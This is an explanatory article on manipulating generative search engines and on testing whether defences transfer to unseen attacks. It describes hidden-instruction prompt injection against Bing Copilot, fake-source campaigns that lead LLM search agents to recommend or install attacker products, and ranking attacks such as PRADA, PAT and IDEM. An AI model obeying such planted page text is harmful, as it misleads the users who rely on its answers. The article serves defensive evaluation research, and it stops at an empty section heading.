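# Do defences against search-result manipulation work on attacks they were not trained on?

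## How search results are manipulated and how defences are built

Search-result manipulation means altering or adding web content so that a search system ranks it higher, cites it more often or treats it as more credible than it deserves. The practice is about as old as web search, and for most of its history the aim was a high place in a list of links. Generative search engines retrieve pages and have a language model write one answer with citations, so the aim is now to get a page into that answer, since users don't see the pages left out. Rewriting a page to make these engines more likely to select and cite it is called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Defence is hard in large part because much GEO is honest, and changes such as a clearer heading or a well-placed statistic also help human readers.

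Businesses have a financial incentive to manipulate search results. Mint's *How businesses are manipulating ChatGPT results* describes small and midsize businesses that pay heavily for favourable mentions by chatbots. It also cites the analytics firm Similarweb, which counted more than 230 million visits a month through chatbot links by September 2025, three times as many as a year earlier.

Some manipulation needs little skill. A BBC reporter, Thomas Germain, published a blog post that falsely claimed he was a champion hot-dog eater, and the major AI search tools were repeating the claim in less than 24 hours, according to India TV News' *AI chatbots can be manipulated with fake content, Google tightens rules*. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* attributes such cases to "data voids", questions on which the web holds few sources to check against. Southern's *AI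 Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (2026) reports that four tools cited an invented concept within a week, while claims planted on other topics mostly failed. This seems consistent with the data-void explanation, since an invented concept has no genuine pages to compete with. Competing pages do not always prevent manipulation, though. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended a made-up deodorant brand over real products.

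### One query and ten pages

For example, a shopper might ask a search engine which camera a beginner should buy. The engine first searches an index for pages that match the question in wording or meaning, and retrieves ten. Nine are honest (magazine reviews, a forum thread, makers' own pages), and the tenth belongs to the seller of an obscure camera. A second model, called a reranker, scores each page against the question and passes on the five highest-scoring pages. A language model then reads those five and writes the answer, with a numbered citation to the source page after each sentence.

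*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses these proportions in its tests. In a slightly different set-up, *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) cuts pages into overlapping pieces of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), retrieves up to 50 pieces based on both shared words and similar meaning, and gives the model the best twelve to read. In product search, one model often does the ranking alone, reading all ten listings and returning them in order. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement.

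The camera seller can gain at each step. At retrieval, the page has to be among the ten selected, and traditional search engine optimisation, such as matching query words and gaining incoming links, still helps. At reranking, making the cut matters more than the exact rank. A page that moves from eighth to fifth goes from unread to read, while a move from fourth to second probably changes less. In the last step, the page competes to be cited and to influence the answer, and the seller can address the language model directly with arguments or commands.

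In Li and colleagues' undefended runs, 345 of 616 manipulated pages remained after each set of results was cut to five. GPT-5.5 cited about 280, or roughly four in five of the manipulated pages it read. This count includes pages that the model would have cited in their original form, so it measures how often manipulated pages were cited more than how much manipulation increased citations.

### What each kind of attack leaves in the text

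The oldest kinds of manipulation are keyword stuffing, which repeats the words of likely queries, and link spam, which builds sites only to link to other sites. Keyword stuffing produces abnormal word frequencies, while link spam may leave a trace only in the pattern of links and not in the page's own text.

When neural networks took over ranking, researchers found subtler edits. *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) covers three of them. PRADA replaces the words that most affect the ranker's score with near-synonyms, which tends to leave slightly wrong words and sometimes broken grammar. PAT adds a few trigger words to the start of the page, chosen mainly to raise the score but also to stay somewhat readable. IDEM has a language model write a sentence connecting the query to the page, then inserts it where it fits best. For example, a page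 about cleaning lenses might gain a fluent sentence about beginners choosing a camera. The grammar is fine, and the only sign of the edit may be a slight change of subject.

Later attacks adapt trigger words to language models. An optimiser with access to the ranker's internal weights composes a string and appends it to a product description. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, measured how these strings affect perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. They divided the perplexity of the edited description by that of the original. Three such methods gave ratios of 1.56, 4.32 and 8.97, and the higher ratios indicate plainly garbled text.

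In fluent GEO rewriting, a language model rewrites the whole page in a more authoritative, citable style, with more statistics, quotations and sources. The version that Li and colleagues study leaves the facts unchanged. The six strongest rewriting styles in Nimase and colleagues' comparison had perplexity ratios between 0.36 and 0.86, meaning that the rewritten pages were more predictable than the originals. The remaining trace is a density of features that good pages also have, and Li and colleagues hold that optimisation and manipulation differ here in intent rather than in mechanism. If they are right, the content of a page is not enough to fully separate the two.

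Appended reviews and reasoning leave much more for a defence to detect. Yu and colleagues used CORE, an attack method that revises its added text until the target ranks first or five rounds have passed. In one example, the text added to a listing for a car's valve hose was a first-person story by a buyer who tried several named rivals, saw each one fail, and found this hose the best. It moved the listing from tenth place to first. Such text argues for the product and is long, so the attacked listings had a median of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest ones.

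A false claim in a well-written page may leave no stylistic trace. Zheng and colleagues made two equally optimised rewrites of each source page, one faithful to the facts and one containing a targeted falsehood supported by invented authorities and fake citations. They kept only rewrites that passed a test of naturalness and similarity to the original, which about 27% of the false ones did. The two versions differ mainly in whether a statement is true, which a detector given only the page cannot check directly.

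The last family of attacks, embedded instructions, addresses the language model directly. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) treats these instructions as the main form of preference manipulation attack, in which the owner of a page or plugin writes text to make a language model favour the owner's product. In one experiment, Bing Copilot was asked to choose between real cameras from established brands and fictitious ones, some of whose pages contained an instruction in tiny white type that a human visitor would not see. Copilot recommended the fictitious camera 34.0% of the time without the attack and 59.4% with it, and the real cameras 57.9% of the time in both conditions. These attacks leave a trace on the page in the form of a sentence addressed to a model instead of a buyer, often hidden by formatting.

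Nestaas and colleagues named their own website in the queries, because the dummy pages would not otherwise have turned up. The camera experiment therefore tests only the last step of the pipeline, after the pages have been retrieved. In a smaller test that partly covers retrieval, an instruction in a footnote of the group's GitHub page swayed Bing Copilot, GPT-4o and Perplexity. That page already ranked among the top five results for the group's name. The researchers reported the weakness in March 2024 and Microsoft added protections, so the percentages describe an older system, but the incentive to attack is likely to persist. Each seller did better by attacking than by not attacking, whatever the others did, yet when several attacked at once all of them lost recommendations, which is a form of the prisoner's dilemma.

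Studies differ in how they divide attacks into families. For instance, Li and colleagues count seven GEO methods as seven attack types, though all seven fit the description of fluent rewriting above.

### What defences are built from

The simplest defence puts a threshold on a text statistic. Chen and colleagues tried three: a "spamicity" score based on word frequencies, a grammar score, and perplexity. For a text of *L* tokens perplexity is

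$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big[-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=2}^{L}\log p(x_\ell\mid x_{<\ell})\Big]$$

where *p* is the probability that a language model, usually a small one such as GPT-2, gives to each token after the ones before it. A filter demotes or removes any page above a chosen value. Yu and colleagues compute the figure in windows of ten tokens and keep the worst window, since a short garbled string would disappear in the average of a long listing.

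A written rubric puts the criterion into words and has a language model apply it. In Yu and colleagues' system, SCI-Defense, the model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasion devices: appeals to authority, social proof, manufactured urgency, disparaging comparison, and a guided narrative that ends in a verdict. The overall score is

$$S=\max\Big(\sum_{j} w_j s_j,\; b(m)\Big),\qquad b(m)=0.5+0.6\,(m-0.65)\ \text{ if } m\ge 0.65,\ \text{else } 0$$

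with fixed weights *w* that sum to 1 and *m* the highest single score. The system flags a listing at 0.55. Suppose the camera page scores 0.8 for disparaging its rivals and zero on everything else. The weighted sum is only 0.16, but *b* comes to 0.59 and the page goes to the bottom of the list. At 0.7 it would have reached 0.53 and passed. In practice, then, one forceful device decides. Two cheaper checks, for garbled strings and for inflated relevance, run beside the rubric.

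Classifiers learn the criterion from examples. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two pre-trained language models, on pairs of original and manipulated passages, with almost 144,000 manipulated ones in the training set. Zheng and colleagues' C-GEO Guard needs only 293 manipulated documents. It learns to turn text into vectors so that manipulated pieces lie near one another and away from honest ones, including honest GEO rewrites. It then averages the vectors of each known class of attack into a centre and blocks a new piece if its vector is close enough to any centre, so it can stop a new kind of attack only if the attack's vectors lie near those of a known one.

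A reranker trained to demote attacks gives no verdict on any page. Li and colleagues leave an existing reranker unchanged and train a small add-on with two kinds of preference: the original page should outrank its manipulated version, and so should another honest page for the same query. If $s_0$ is the old score and $s_\theta$ the new one, training pushes up

$$\big[s_\theta(\text{honest})-s_\theta(\text{attack})\big]-\big[s_0(\text{honest})-s_0(\text{attack})\big]$$

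which is the improvement in the honest page's lead. The second kind of preference is there because training on matched pairs alone might teach the add-on the quirks of those pairs. A further term in the training penalises it for treating the two honest pages differently.

The same group's other component uses past failures to write guidance for the model that answers queries. That model first answers a batch of queries whose search results include known attacks. A second model compares the answers that went wrong, either by citing an attack or by avoiding good pages, with those that went right. It then writes or revises short rules about what to distrust, what to protect, and how to tell the two apart. After 36 such cases the rules are final, and the answering model gets them in its prompt with every new query. This component does not retrain the answering model, and a person can read all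 the rules it has learned.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) lists other kinds of measures, including keeping instructions separate from retrieved content and comparing several independent sources. These do not depend in the same way on knowing what an attack looks like.

Defences fall on a scale from learned to fixed-rule. A learned defence takes its parameters or written guidance from examples of attacks, while a fixed-rule defence applies a signal that someone chose without such training. Li and colleagues' version of the perplexity filter is close to the fixed end because its threshold, 45.63, is the 99th percentile of 120 honest pages and was set without using any attacks. Chen and colleagues also use perplexity, but they search for the threshold that works best on a set containing attacks. SCI-Defense is harder to place. Its weights were set before the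 experiments, but Yu and colleagues chose its thresholds on 288 sample attacks. They also cite the CORE attack as one reason for including two of its five devices, which shows that knowledge of particular attacks can enter a rule through its author's choices as well as through its parameters.

### Counting catches and mistakes

A filter's recall is the share of manipulated pages it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest pages it flags. Suppose a filter is run on the camera query and 99 others like it, each with one manipulated page and nine honest ones. If it flags 80 of the 100 manipulated pages and 18 of the 900 honest ones, its recall is 80% and its FPR is 2%. Neither number means much alone, since a filter that flags everything has perfect recall. When tested on fluent rewriting, Li and colleagues' perplexity filter flagged 15 of 616 manipulated pages (2.4% recall)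 and 252 of 5,544 honest ones (4.5% FPR), which is worse than flagging pages at random at the same overall rate.

Recall counts all attacks equally, including those that would have failed anyway. Of the 1,152 attacks in Yu and colleagues' test, only 467 lifted their target into the top three from below. The attack success rate (ASR) instead measures the share of attacks that reach their goal, which suits defences that may never flag anything, such as a trained reranker or a set of written rules. But each study defines that goal differently, so success rates from different studies are not comparable, even where the percentages look alike. Suppose the manipulated camera page climbs from eighth to fourth, and the answer cites it for a detail about battery life but recommends a different camera. Li and colleagues would count the attack as a success because they count any citation. It would fail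 by a top-three standard like Yu and colleagues', and Nestaas and colleagues would not count it as a successful recommendation either. Zheng and colleagues would check whether the answer asserts the planted falsehood, and give half a point if it hedges.

All these figures depend on which attacks are in the test. Suppose the engine's operator has trained a defence on stuffed and rewritten pages, and the camera seller then switches to appended reviews. The operator has measured recall only on the old attacks. Recall may hold up on the new one if the defence has learned something that manipulated pages have in common, but it may collapse if the defence has learned features specific to the two old methods. The transfer gap is the difference between the same defence's performance on the old attacks and on the new one, at the same threshold. Chen and colleagues raised the problem in 2023 and divided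 their data by attack method, so that a detector trained on one attack could be tested on another.

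## How a held-out attack is constructed

To test a defence on new attacks, a tester keeps some attacks out of everything used to build it, including its training data, the data used to set its thresholds and any examples in its prompts. The meaning of a good score depends on how these held-out attacks are new. Researchers use "unseen" both for a known trick on a new page and for an attack that works in an entirely different way. Success against a known trick on a new page is much weaker evidence that the defence will work on attacks it wasn't trained on.

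### What can be new

The easiest test changes only the query. Suppose the search engine's operator trains a defence on a camera page rewritten to rank for "best camera for beginners", then tests it on the same page rewritten for "best camera for travel". A good score shows that the defence did not just memorise one pairing of query and page, but it may still recognise the page. Testing on a new source page rules that out. Both tests use the same attack method as the training data, so a good score on either shows only that the defence can detect that method on a new query or page.

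*PP3D* (2025) describes a slightly harder test. PP3D is a browser tool that examines images of web pages to detect those that trick visitors, for instance into installing fake software. Its developers trained ten versions, each with a different scam campaign left out of the training data. Every version caught at least 99% of the pages from the campaign it had not seen, at a false positive rate of 1%. But several of the ten campaigns were of the same type and differed mainly in the software on offer and the look of the page. The result is therefore good evidence that PP3D can detect new campaigns of a familiar type, but weaker evidence that it can detect new types of scam.

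A tester can also change the model that writes the attacks. Language models have habits of phrasing, and a defence trained on one model's rewrites may learn those habits instead of the manipulation. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used 528 fake web sources to test whether search agents (language models that search the web and answer from what they find) would recommend an attacker's product. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the sources, so human reviewers removed repeated phrases, clustered publication dates and reused author names. As a further check, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of the attacks from scratch. With GPT-5.4-mini as the search agent, at most one outcome in 308 changed. But GPT-5.4-mini had already resisted more than 99% of the original attacks, so we can't learn much from this result about agents that the attacks often fool.

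An attack that uses a new method but the same mechanism is a harder test still. The seven fluent-rewriting methods that Li and colleagues use, for example, differ in how they decide what to rewrite. If a defence succeeds on a method kept out of training, it is not tied to one procedure. It may still depend on traits common to all fluent rewriting, which would not help if the camera seller hid an instruction in white type instead.

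A held-out attack can use a different mechanism from the attacks in training. For example, a defence trained on near-synonym swaps can be tested on inserted sentences. A good score suggests that the defence detects something that different kinds of manipulation have in common. One success isn't enough to show what that is, because the two mechanisms may share an incidental side effect, such as making pages longer.

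Finally, a held-out attack can differ in the attacker's goal. In Chen, Ren and colleagues' main test, three fake sources that seemed to agree independently got GPT-5.4-mini to recommend the target in one case out of 44. The researchers then used the same technique to promote invented add-ons for AI agents, where a recommendation amounts to a command to install, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18. The very low success rate for the first goal did not carry over to the second, but the subject matter also changed, so the goal may not explain the whole difference. Both results concern the model's own resistance, not a trained defence.

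This order from weak to strong is approximate. An attack with a familiar mechanism and a new goal could easily be less challenging than one with a new mechanism and the old goal.

### Four ways to arrange the test

To build a cross-attack matrix, researchers train one copy of the defence on each attack family and test every copy on every family. With *K* families, this takes *K* rounds of training and gives *K* × *K* scores. Chen and colleagues did this for PRADA, PAT and IDEM, using 50,000 queries for training and 3,489 others for testing. For each query and each attack, they picked a different passage ranked between 51st and 1,000th, and kept the altered version only if it ranked higher than the original. This left between 3,255 and 3,472 manipulated passages per attack in the test set. Their trained classifiers performed very well on the attack they were trained on, but mostly close to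 chance on the others. *WAInjectBench* (2025) reports a similar pattern for attacks on agents that browse the web.

A matrix of this kind helps show which attacks resemble each other, but it is a hard test for the defence because a classifier trained on only one attack cannot learn what several attacks share. Leave-one-family-out testing lets the classifier learn from several attacks. The tester trains it on all families but one, tests it on the omitted family, and repeats this until each family has been omitted once.

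*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports such a test on AdvGuard, a detector for queries that try to make a chatbot reveal its operator's hidden instructions. AdvGuard caught 99.90% of the attacks in one of the four families and all of those in the other three, with no false positives. So new families do not always defeat a learned detector. However, the attacks in all four families have the same goal, and we cannot tell from the scores alone whether AdvGuard generalises well or the families are much alike.

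The choice of honest examples also affects how hard a held-out test is. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a test with seven attack families in which the researchers removed each family from the training data and from the worked examples they gave to language models. They also removed honest sessions from the machines on which those attacks had run. Otherwise, a detector might have learned the normal activity of those machines in training, which would make the test easier than a real encounter with a new attack.

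Leave-one-dataset-out testing holds back everything from one source of data, whatever attacks it contains. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied it to detectors of malicious prompts, using each of 17 datasets in turn as the test set. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. If a dataset consists entirely of harmless office emails, a detector can score well in ordinary cross-validation by learning that emails are safe. Fomin's detectors did markedly worse on held-out datasets than in cross-validation.

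A held-out dataset may still closely resemble datasets used in training. Two of Fomin's datasets contained direct requests for harmful help. The detector caught 71.1% of these requests when one dataset at a time was held out, and 44.6% when the whole category was held out. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its rules, holding out the whole category made almost no difference (70.8% against 69.8%). An audit also found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, had exact duplicates in another dataset. Some benign test prompts therefore also appeared in training, which may have made the reported false positive rates slightly too low.

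A single partition takes the least work. The tester labels some attack families as seen and the rest as unseen, trains once, and compares the two groups. Li and colleagues did this with three seen methods and four unseen ones. There are 35 ways to choose three methods out of seven, and a different choice could have given a noticeably better or worse result. Testing only one partition doesn't measure how much the result depends on that choice.

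### The mean, the worst family and the gap

Let $R_k(\tau)$ be the recall of a defence on family $k$ at threshold $\tau$, with $S$ the set of seen families and $H$ the set of held-out ones. The mean held-out score, the worst-family score and the transfer gap are

$$M=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\in H}R_k(\tau),\qquad W=\min_{k\in H}R_k(\tau),\qquad G=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}R_k(\tau)-M$$

In leave-one-family-out testing, $H$ contains one family in each round, so the tester takes the mean and minimum over all rounds and averages the gaps. For attack success rates, where lower is better, the worst family has the highest rate and the gap changes sign.

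The table below is an invented matrix for four families from the camera example. Each cell gives recall in per cent, with every threshold set so that the defence flags 2% of honest pages.

| Trained on | Keyword stuffing | Garbled strings | Appended reviews | Fluent rewriting | Mean *M* | Worst *W* | Gap *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword stuffing | 98 | 96 | 95 | 10 | 67 | 10 | 31 |
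| Garbled strings | 94 | 98 | 90 | 5 | 63 | 5 | 35 |
| Appended reviews | 92 | 89 | 96 | 14 | 65 | 14 | 31 |
| Fluent rewriting | 70 | 62 | 69 | 91 | 67 | 62 | 24 |

The defences trained on stuffing and on rewriting have the same mean, 67%. But if a seller discovers that the stuffing-trained defence is weak against fluent rewriting and switches to it, 90% of the manipulated pages get past. The best switch against the rewriting-trained defence gets only 38% past. Attackers can choose whatever works, so the result for the attack family a defence handles worst seems more relevant to an operator than the mean, which would be the right figure if attackers chose their methods at random and in equal shares. An adaptive attacker may also find a method that gets even more pages past.

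A defence that catches 5% of every family has a gap of zero, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a defence works. Accuracy can also hide how few attacks a detector catches. Chen and colleagues report accuracy on sets that are half honest and half manipulated, where a useless detector gets 50%. Their BERT classifier, trained on PRADA's word swaps and tested on PAT's trigger words, had an accuracy of 54.3% but a recall of only 10.8%.

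### The split in GEO-DefenseBench

Li and colleagues built the GEO-DefenseBench test set for GEO Defender, which combines a trained reranker with written guidance. They ran a web search for each of 100 queries to get ten honest pages, picked one as the source page, and rewrote it separately with each of the seven methods. A query, its ten pages and all the rewrites form a query group. Each attack instance consists of one rewrite and the nine other pages, so 100 groups and seven methods allow 700 instances.

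| Use | Query groups | Methods | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the defence | 12 | 3 seen | 36 |
| Testing on seen methods | 88 | 3 seen | 264 |
| Testing on unseen methods | 88 | 4 unseen | 352 |
| Neither | 12 | 4 unseen | 48 |

The seen methods are AgenticGEO, AutoGEO and MAGEO, and the unseen ones are GEO, GEO-SFE, IF-GEO and RAID-GSEO. All 616 test instances have new queries and new source pages, and 352 of them also use an unseen method. An average over the whole test set therefore does not measure performance on unseen methods alone, since about 43% of the instances use seen ones. The fair comparison is between the 264 instances with seen methods and the 352 with unseen methods. Both groups contain the same 88 queries and source pages, so easier topics cannot explain a difference between them. Chen and colleagues' matrix lacks this pairing because each attack altered different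 passages, though with more than 3,000 passages per attack, differences between the passages should largely average out.

The split is by query group because rewrites of the same page are very similar. If the camera page and its AutoGEO version were in the training set and its IF-GEO version in the test set, GEO Defender's reranker could succeed by memorising the camera page. If Li and colleagues had drawn their 36 training instances at random from all 700, those instances would have come from about 31 groups, and about 181 of the remaining 664 would have shared a source page with a training instance. With the more usual 80/20 split between training and testing, almost every test instance would have done so.

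The same relationships affect how certain the results are. If the camera page answers the query better than its nine competitors, all seven rewrites of it will probably be cited, and if it is a poor match, perhaps none will. The 616 outcomes therefore carry less information than 616 independent ones would. With *m* variants per query and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, the effective number of observations is

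$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the 616 instances give as much information as 154 independent ones. For an attack success rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.7 percentage points. Wrongly treating all 616 as independent would give 2.4.

A cluster bootstrap accounts for the correlation between variants of the same query without requiring an estimate of it. It draws 88 queries at random with replacement, includes all seven variants of each, and recomputes the result. Repeating this many times shows how much the result varies, which gives a confidence interval. Li and colleagues did this 10,000 times for their ratings of answer quality, but they give no such intervals for attack success. Those intervals would have covered only the chance selection of queries, not the choice of methods, and a claim about new methods in general would still rest on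 a sample of four methods.

### How a held-out test can mislead

Shared source pages are the simplest leak, and splitting by group prevents it. Choosing a threshold can cause a subtler leak. If the tester picks the threshold that works best on the held-out family, the defence uses information it would not have in practice. Li and colleagues avoided this by setting their perplexity filter's threshold using only honest pages from the 12 training groups. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a comparison of detectors for malicious instructions in text, fixes all thresholds before the harder tests begin. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a stricter evaluation called Gate AI, which uses one threshold at a low false positive rate for all datasets and removes duplicates across them.

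Other settings can leak in the same way. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) compares a detector of sudden changes in a text's predictability with perplexity filters. The paper correctly tunes the threshold on the remaining attack families and then applies it to the held-out one. The new detector did better than the filters at a high-sensitivity setting, but not at its standard setting, where it scored between 0.45 and 0.49 on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and the filters scored between 0.47 and 0.51. The filters also had an advantage, since the comparison used the window length that gave each of them its best result. The paper reports all this, and its results show how easily one setting can change which method seems to generalise better.

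Fomin's work has a milder case of the problem. The detectors read a language model's internal activations at one layer, and for every model except the main one, Fomin chose the layer where detection was most accurate on the held-out datasets. This can only have raised the held-out scores, so the drop from ordinary testing for those models is, if anything, larger than reported.

Redesign after testing is harder to rule out. Suppose the designer tests a defence on appended reviews, sees it fail, adds a rule about customer stories, and tests again. Appended reviews are then no longer an unseen family, even if none were in the training data. After several rounds, a held-out score may mostly reflect what the designer learned from earlier tests. Li and colleagues stopped updating their written guidance when the 36 training cases ran out, so at least the stopping point did not depend on test results.

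But designers also know the literature, so they may already have read about the attacks that a split holds out. The best remedy is probably to freeze the defence and test it on attacks published afterwards. GEO-DefenseBench does not follow this order. Its unseen methods include the original GEO method, from 2024, which is older than all three seen methods.

### Attacks that never reached the system

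A defence can also get credit for attacks it never faced. An attack succeeds only if the manipulated page reaches the language model and then works on it:

$$\text{ASR}=P(\text{reached})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{reached})$$

In Li and colleagues' test, 271 of the 616 manipulated pages missed the top five even without a defence, so they would have failed anyway. Such failures can distort a comparison between seen and unseen methods. Suppose that, with no defence, 70% of pages made by seen methods reach the model, compared with 30% of those made by unseen methods, and that the model cites 80% of the pages that reach it. The attacks would then succeed 56% and 24% of the time, and a defence that did nothing would appear to work better on unseen attacks than on seen ones. Testers therefore need an undefended baseline for each method. Li and colleagues report their results by method in two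 forms, one of which corrects for this problem by measuring the reduction in the attack's influence relative to the undefended system.

Chen, Ren and colleagues tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each question had one clean version and six attacked ones, and the attacks ranged from hidden text to chains of fake sources citing each other. An attack counted as successful if the agent's final answer recommended the attacker's product, even with caveats. The products were invented, and none of the 572 clean runs recommended one, so a recommendation in an attacked run can reasonably be attributed to the attack.

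The researchers put their own software between the agent and the search engine. It answered the agent's first search with stored Google results in which fake pages took the first place or the first three places, so that any agent that searched would receive the attack. The experiment therefore assumes that the attacker has already won a high ranking, which may be the hardest part in practice.

Three of the models were moved into OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, to test whether its default set-up offered any protection, but many of the agents stopped searching. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 29% of cases and MiniMax-M2.7 in 0.3%, about one case in 308. An agent that answers from memory cannot be misled by a page it never reads, so MiniMax's attack success rate could hardly have exceeded 0.3%, and OpenClaw would have looked like a nearly perfect defence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned a signal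 meaning "no reply" to 60% of the questions because OpenClaw's instructions for group chats told it when to stay silent, and these non-replies would also have counted as resistance.

The researchers therefore added two sentences to each question, one requiring the agent to search and one telling it to reply. They also ran each case in a fresh session so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. All three models then searched in at least 99% of cases. Attacks on MiniMax succeeded 13.6% of the time under OpenClaw and 17.4% without it. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded slightly more often under OpenClaw, at 34.1% compared with 31.4% without it. If Gemini had searched only 29% of the time under OpenClaw and been equally easy to fool when it did, the rate would have been about 10%, and OpenClaw would have seemed to remove two thirds of the risk even though it made the model more vulnerable.

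For a test of held-out attacks, the relevant figures are those from runs where the agent is forced to search, because they distinguish an agent that saw the attack and rejected it from one that never saw it. An operator might also want the unforced figures, since agents do refuse to search, but the protection those figures show would disappear as soon as users asked for current information.

Forcing the first search still leaves exposure unequal. In the main test, without OpenClaw, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.36 searches per case and seemed to rely mostly on its existing knowledge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.90, of which about 1.57 went to the live web and returned only clean results, so it had more clean pages to compare with the fake ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted every attack, averaged 2.31 searches and flagged some of the planted pages as possibly coordinated. All three models had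 low attack success rates, but only for Claude is it fairly clear that the model recognised the attack.

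## The view that learned filters recognise only the attacks they were shown

A filter trained on manipulated pages may learn to recognise only the methods that produced those pages and little else. On this view, a high detection rate on known attacks gives no reason to expect a high rate on a new one. An operator would have to collect examples of each new attack and retrain the filter before it was of any use against that attack. The main evidence is a 2023 experiment, the first direct test of the question for text search.

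### The 2023 experiment

Chen and colleagues built their data from MS MARCO, a public collection of about 8.8 million short passages with search queries. They altered low-ranked passages with the three attacks described earlier. PRADA swaps words for near-synonyms, PAT puts trigger words at the start, and IDEM inserts a fluent linking sentence. They paired each altered passage with its original, which gave 143,897 pairs for training and 10,065 for testing. The two texts in a pair share a topic and most of their words, so a classifier can't succeed by learning which subjects attract spam.

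The classifiers were the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, each with one variant that took only the passage as input and another that also took the query. For the single-attack tests, Chen and colleagues trained for eight passes through the data, checked accuracy every 1,000 steps on separate examples of the same attack, and kept the best version. A passage counted as manipulated if the classifier put the probability of manipulation above 0.5.

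The table gives the percentage of altered passages that each classifier flagged. Bold figures are for attacks in the classifier's training data. The last column gives the percentage of unaltered passages it flagged across all three test sets.

| Trained on | Classifier | PRADA | PAT | IDEM | Originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | BERT, no query | **92.0** | 10.8 | 6.05 | 2.3 |
| PRADA | BERT, with query | **92.6** | 21.4 | 14.9 | 2.4 |
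| PRADA | RoBERTa, no query | **99.8** | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.1 |
| PRADA | RoBERTa, with query | **99.8** | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| PAT | BERT, no query | 3.13 | **99.6** | 4.06 | 0.8 |
| PAT | BERT, with query | 0.95 | **99.6** | 15.0 | 0.3 |
| PAT | RoBERTa, no query | 11.6 | **99.9** | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| PAT | RoBERTa, with query | 10.4 | **99.9** | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| IDEM | BERT, no query | 8.45 | 26.6 | **95.7** | 4.8 |
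| IDEM | BERT, with query | 1.17 | 46.1 | **98.3** | 1.1 |
| IDEM | RoBERTa, no query | 2.18 | 11.7 | **96.1** | 2.6 |
| IDEM | RoBERTa, with query | 1.44 | 37.4 | **98.6** | 0.9 |
| All three | BERT, no query | **90.7** | **99.3** | **92.5** | 4.2 |
| All three | BERT, with query | **90.3** | **99.5** | **97.1** | 1.3 |
| All three | RoBERTa, no query | **99.6** | **99.9** | **93.6** | 1.6 |
| All three | RoBERTa, with query | **99.7** | **99.9** | **98.1** | 0.5 |

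A RoBERTa classifier trained only on PRADA attacks, without the query as input, flagged 99.8% of the PRADA passages, but 13 of the 3,338 PAT passages and none of the 3,472 IDEM passages. The three versions of this classifier, each trained on one attack, had an average recall of 98.6% on that attack and 4.3% on the other two.

Chen and colleagues mainly measure accuracy in this test, which understates the failure because half of each test set consists of original passages. The PRADA-trained RoBERTa scores 50.1% on PAT, about the same as chance, because it accepts nearly every passage, altered or not. Its output would therefore hardly change when the new attack arrived. It scores 66.1% on a test set that mixes all three attacks, but almost all of that score comes from original passages and PRADA attacks.

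The fixed threshold leaves some doubt about how much the classifiers had learned. If a classifier gave PAT passages a probability of 0.02 and their originals 0.001, for example, a much lower threshold would have caught many of the PAT passages. Chen and colleagues give no threshold-free measure for these tests, so the filters may have learned something relevant even though, as built, they failed on new attacks. That failure is still what matters to an operator who has no examples of the new attack to adjust the threshold with.

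The one partial exception to the pattern is training on IDEM and testing on PAT. Chen and colleagues report accuracy above 60% in this case, but that holds for only three of the four classifiers, as RoBERTa without the query reached 54.6%. The four classifiers caught only 11.7% to 46.1% of the PAT passages. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two attacks are similar. Both do add text related to the query, whereas PRADA only replaces words.

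The results with and without the query seem to support this explanation. Giving the classifier the query raised detection or left it about the same in all eight comparisons where the held-out attack was PAT or IDEM, but lowered it in all four where the held-out attack was PRADA. A classifier that can compare the passage with the query may detect added text that matches the query too well, though it also tends to discard relevant, unmanipulated passages for the same reason.

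Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because classifiers trained on IDEM detect PAT much better than classifiers trained on PAT detect IDEM. Those trained on PAT caught at most 15.0% of IDEM passages, and the two RoBERTa versions caught about 0.2%. One possible reason is that PAT always puts its trigger words at the start of the passage. A classifier trained on PAT needs to learn only that pattern, while one trained on IDEM has to learn something about out-of-place text anywhere in the passage.

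RoBERTa, when not given the query, reached 98.0% accuracy after training on all three attacks. A single classifier can therefore handle all three, but no attack in that test was new to it. Chen and colleagues did not try training on two attacks and testing on the third. This is a serious gap in the evidence for the pessimistic view, since an operator would normally train on every attack available. Li and colleagues do train on several methods and test on others, but their reranker compares pages with one another and never labels one as manipulated, so their experiment does not repeat Chen and colleagues' test.

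Chen and colleagues also used only three attacks, all of which make small edits to short passages and target the same ranking model. These give six combinations of training attack and held-out attack, which are not independent. The result is strong evidence about classifiers trained on a single attack of this kind, but weaker evidence about learned filters in general.

### Shortcut learning

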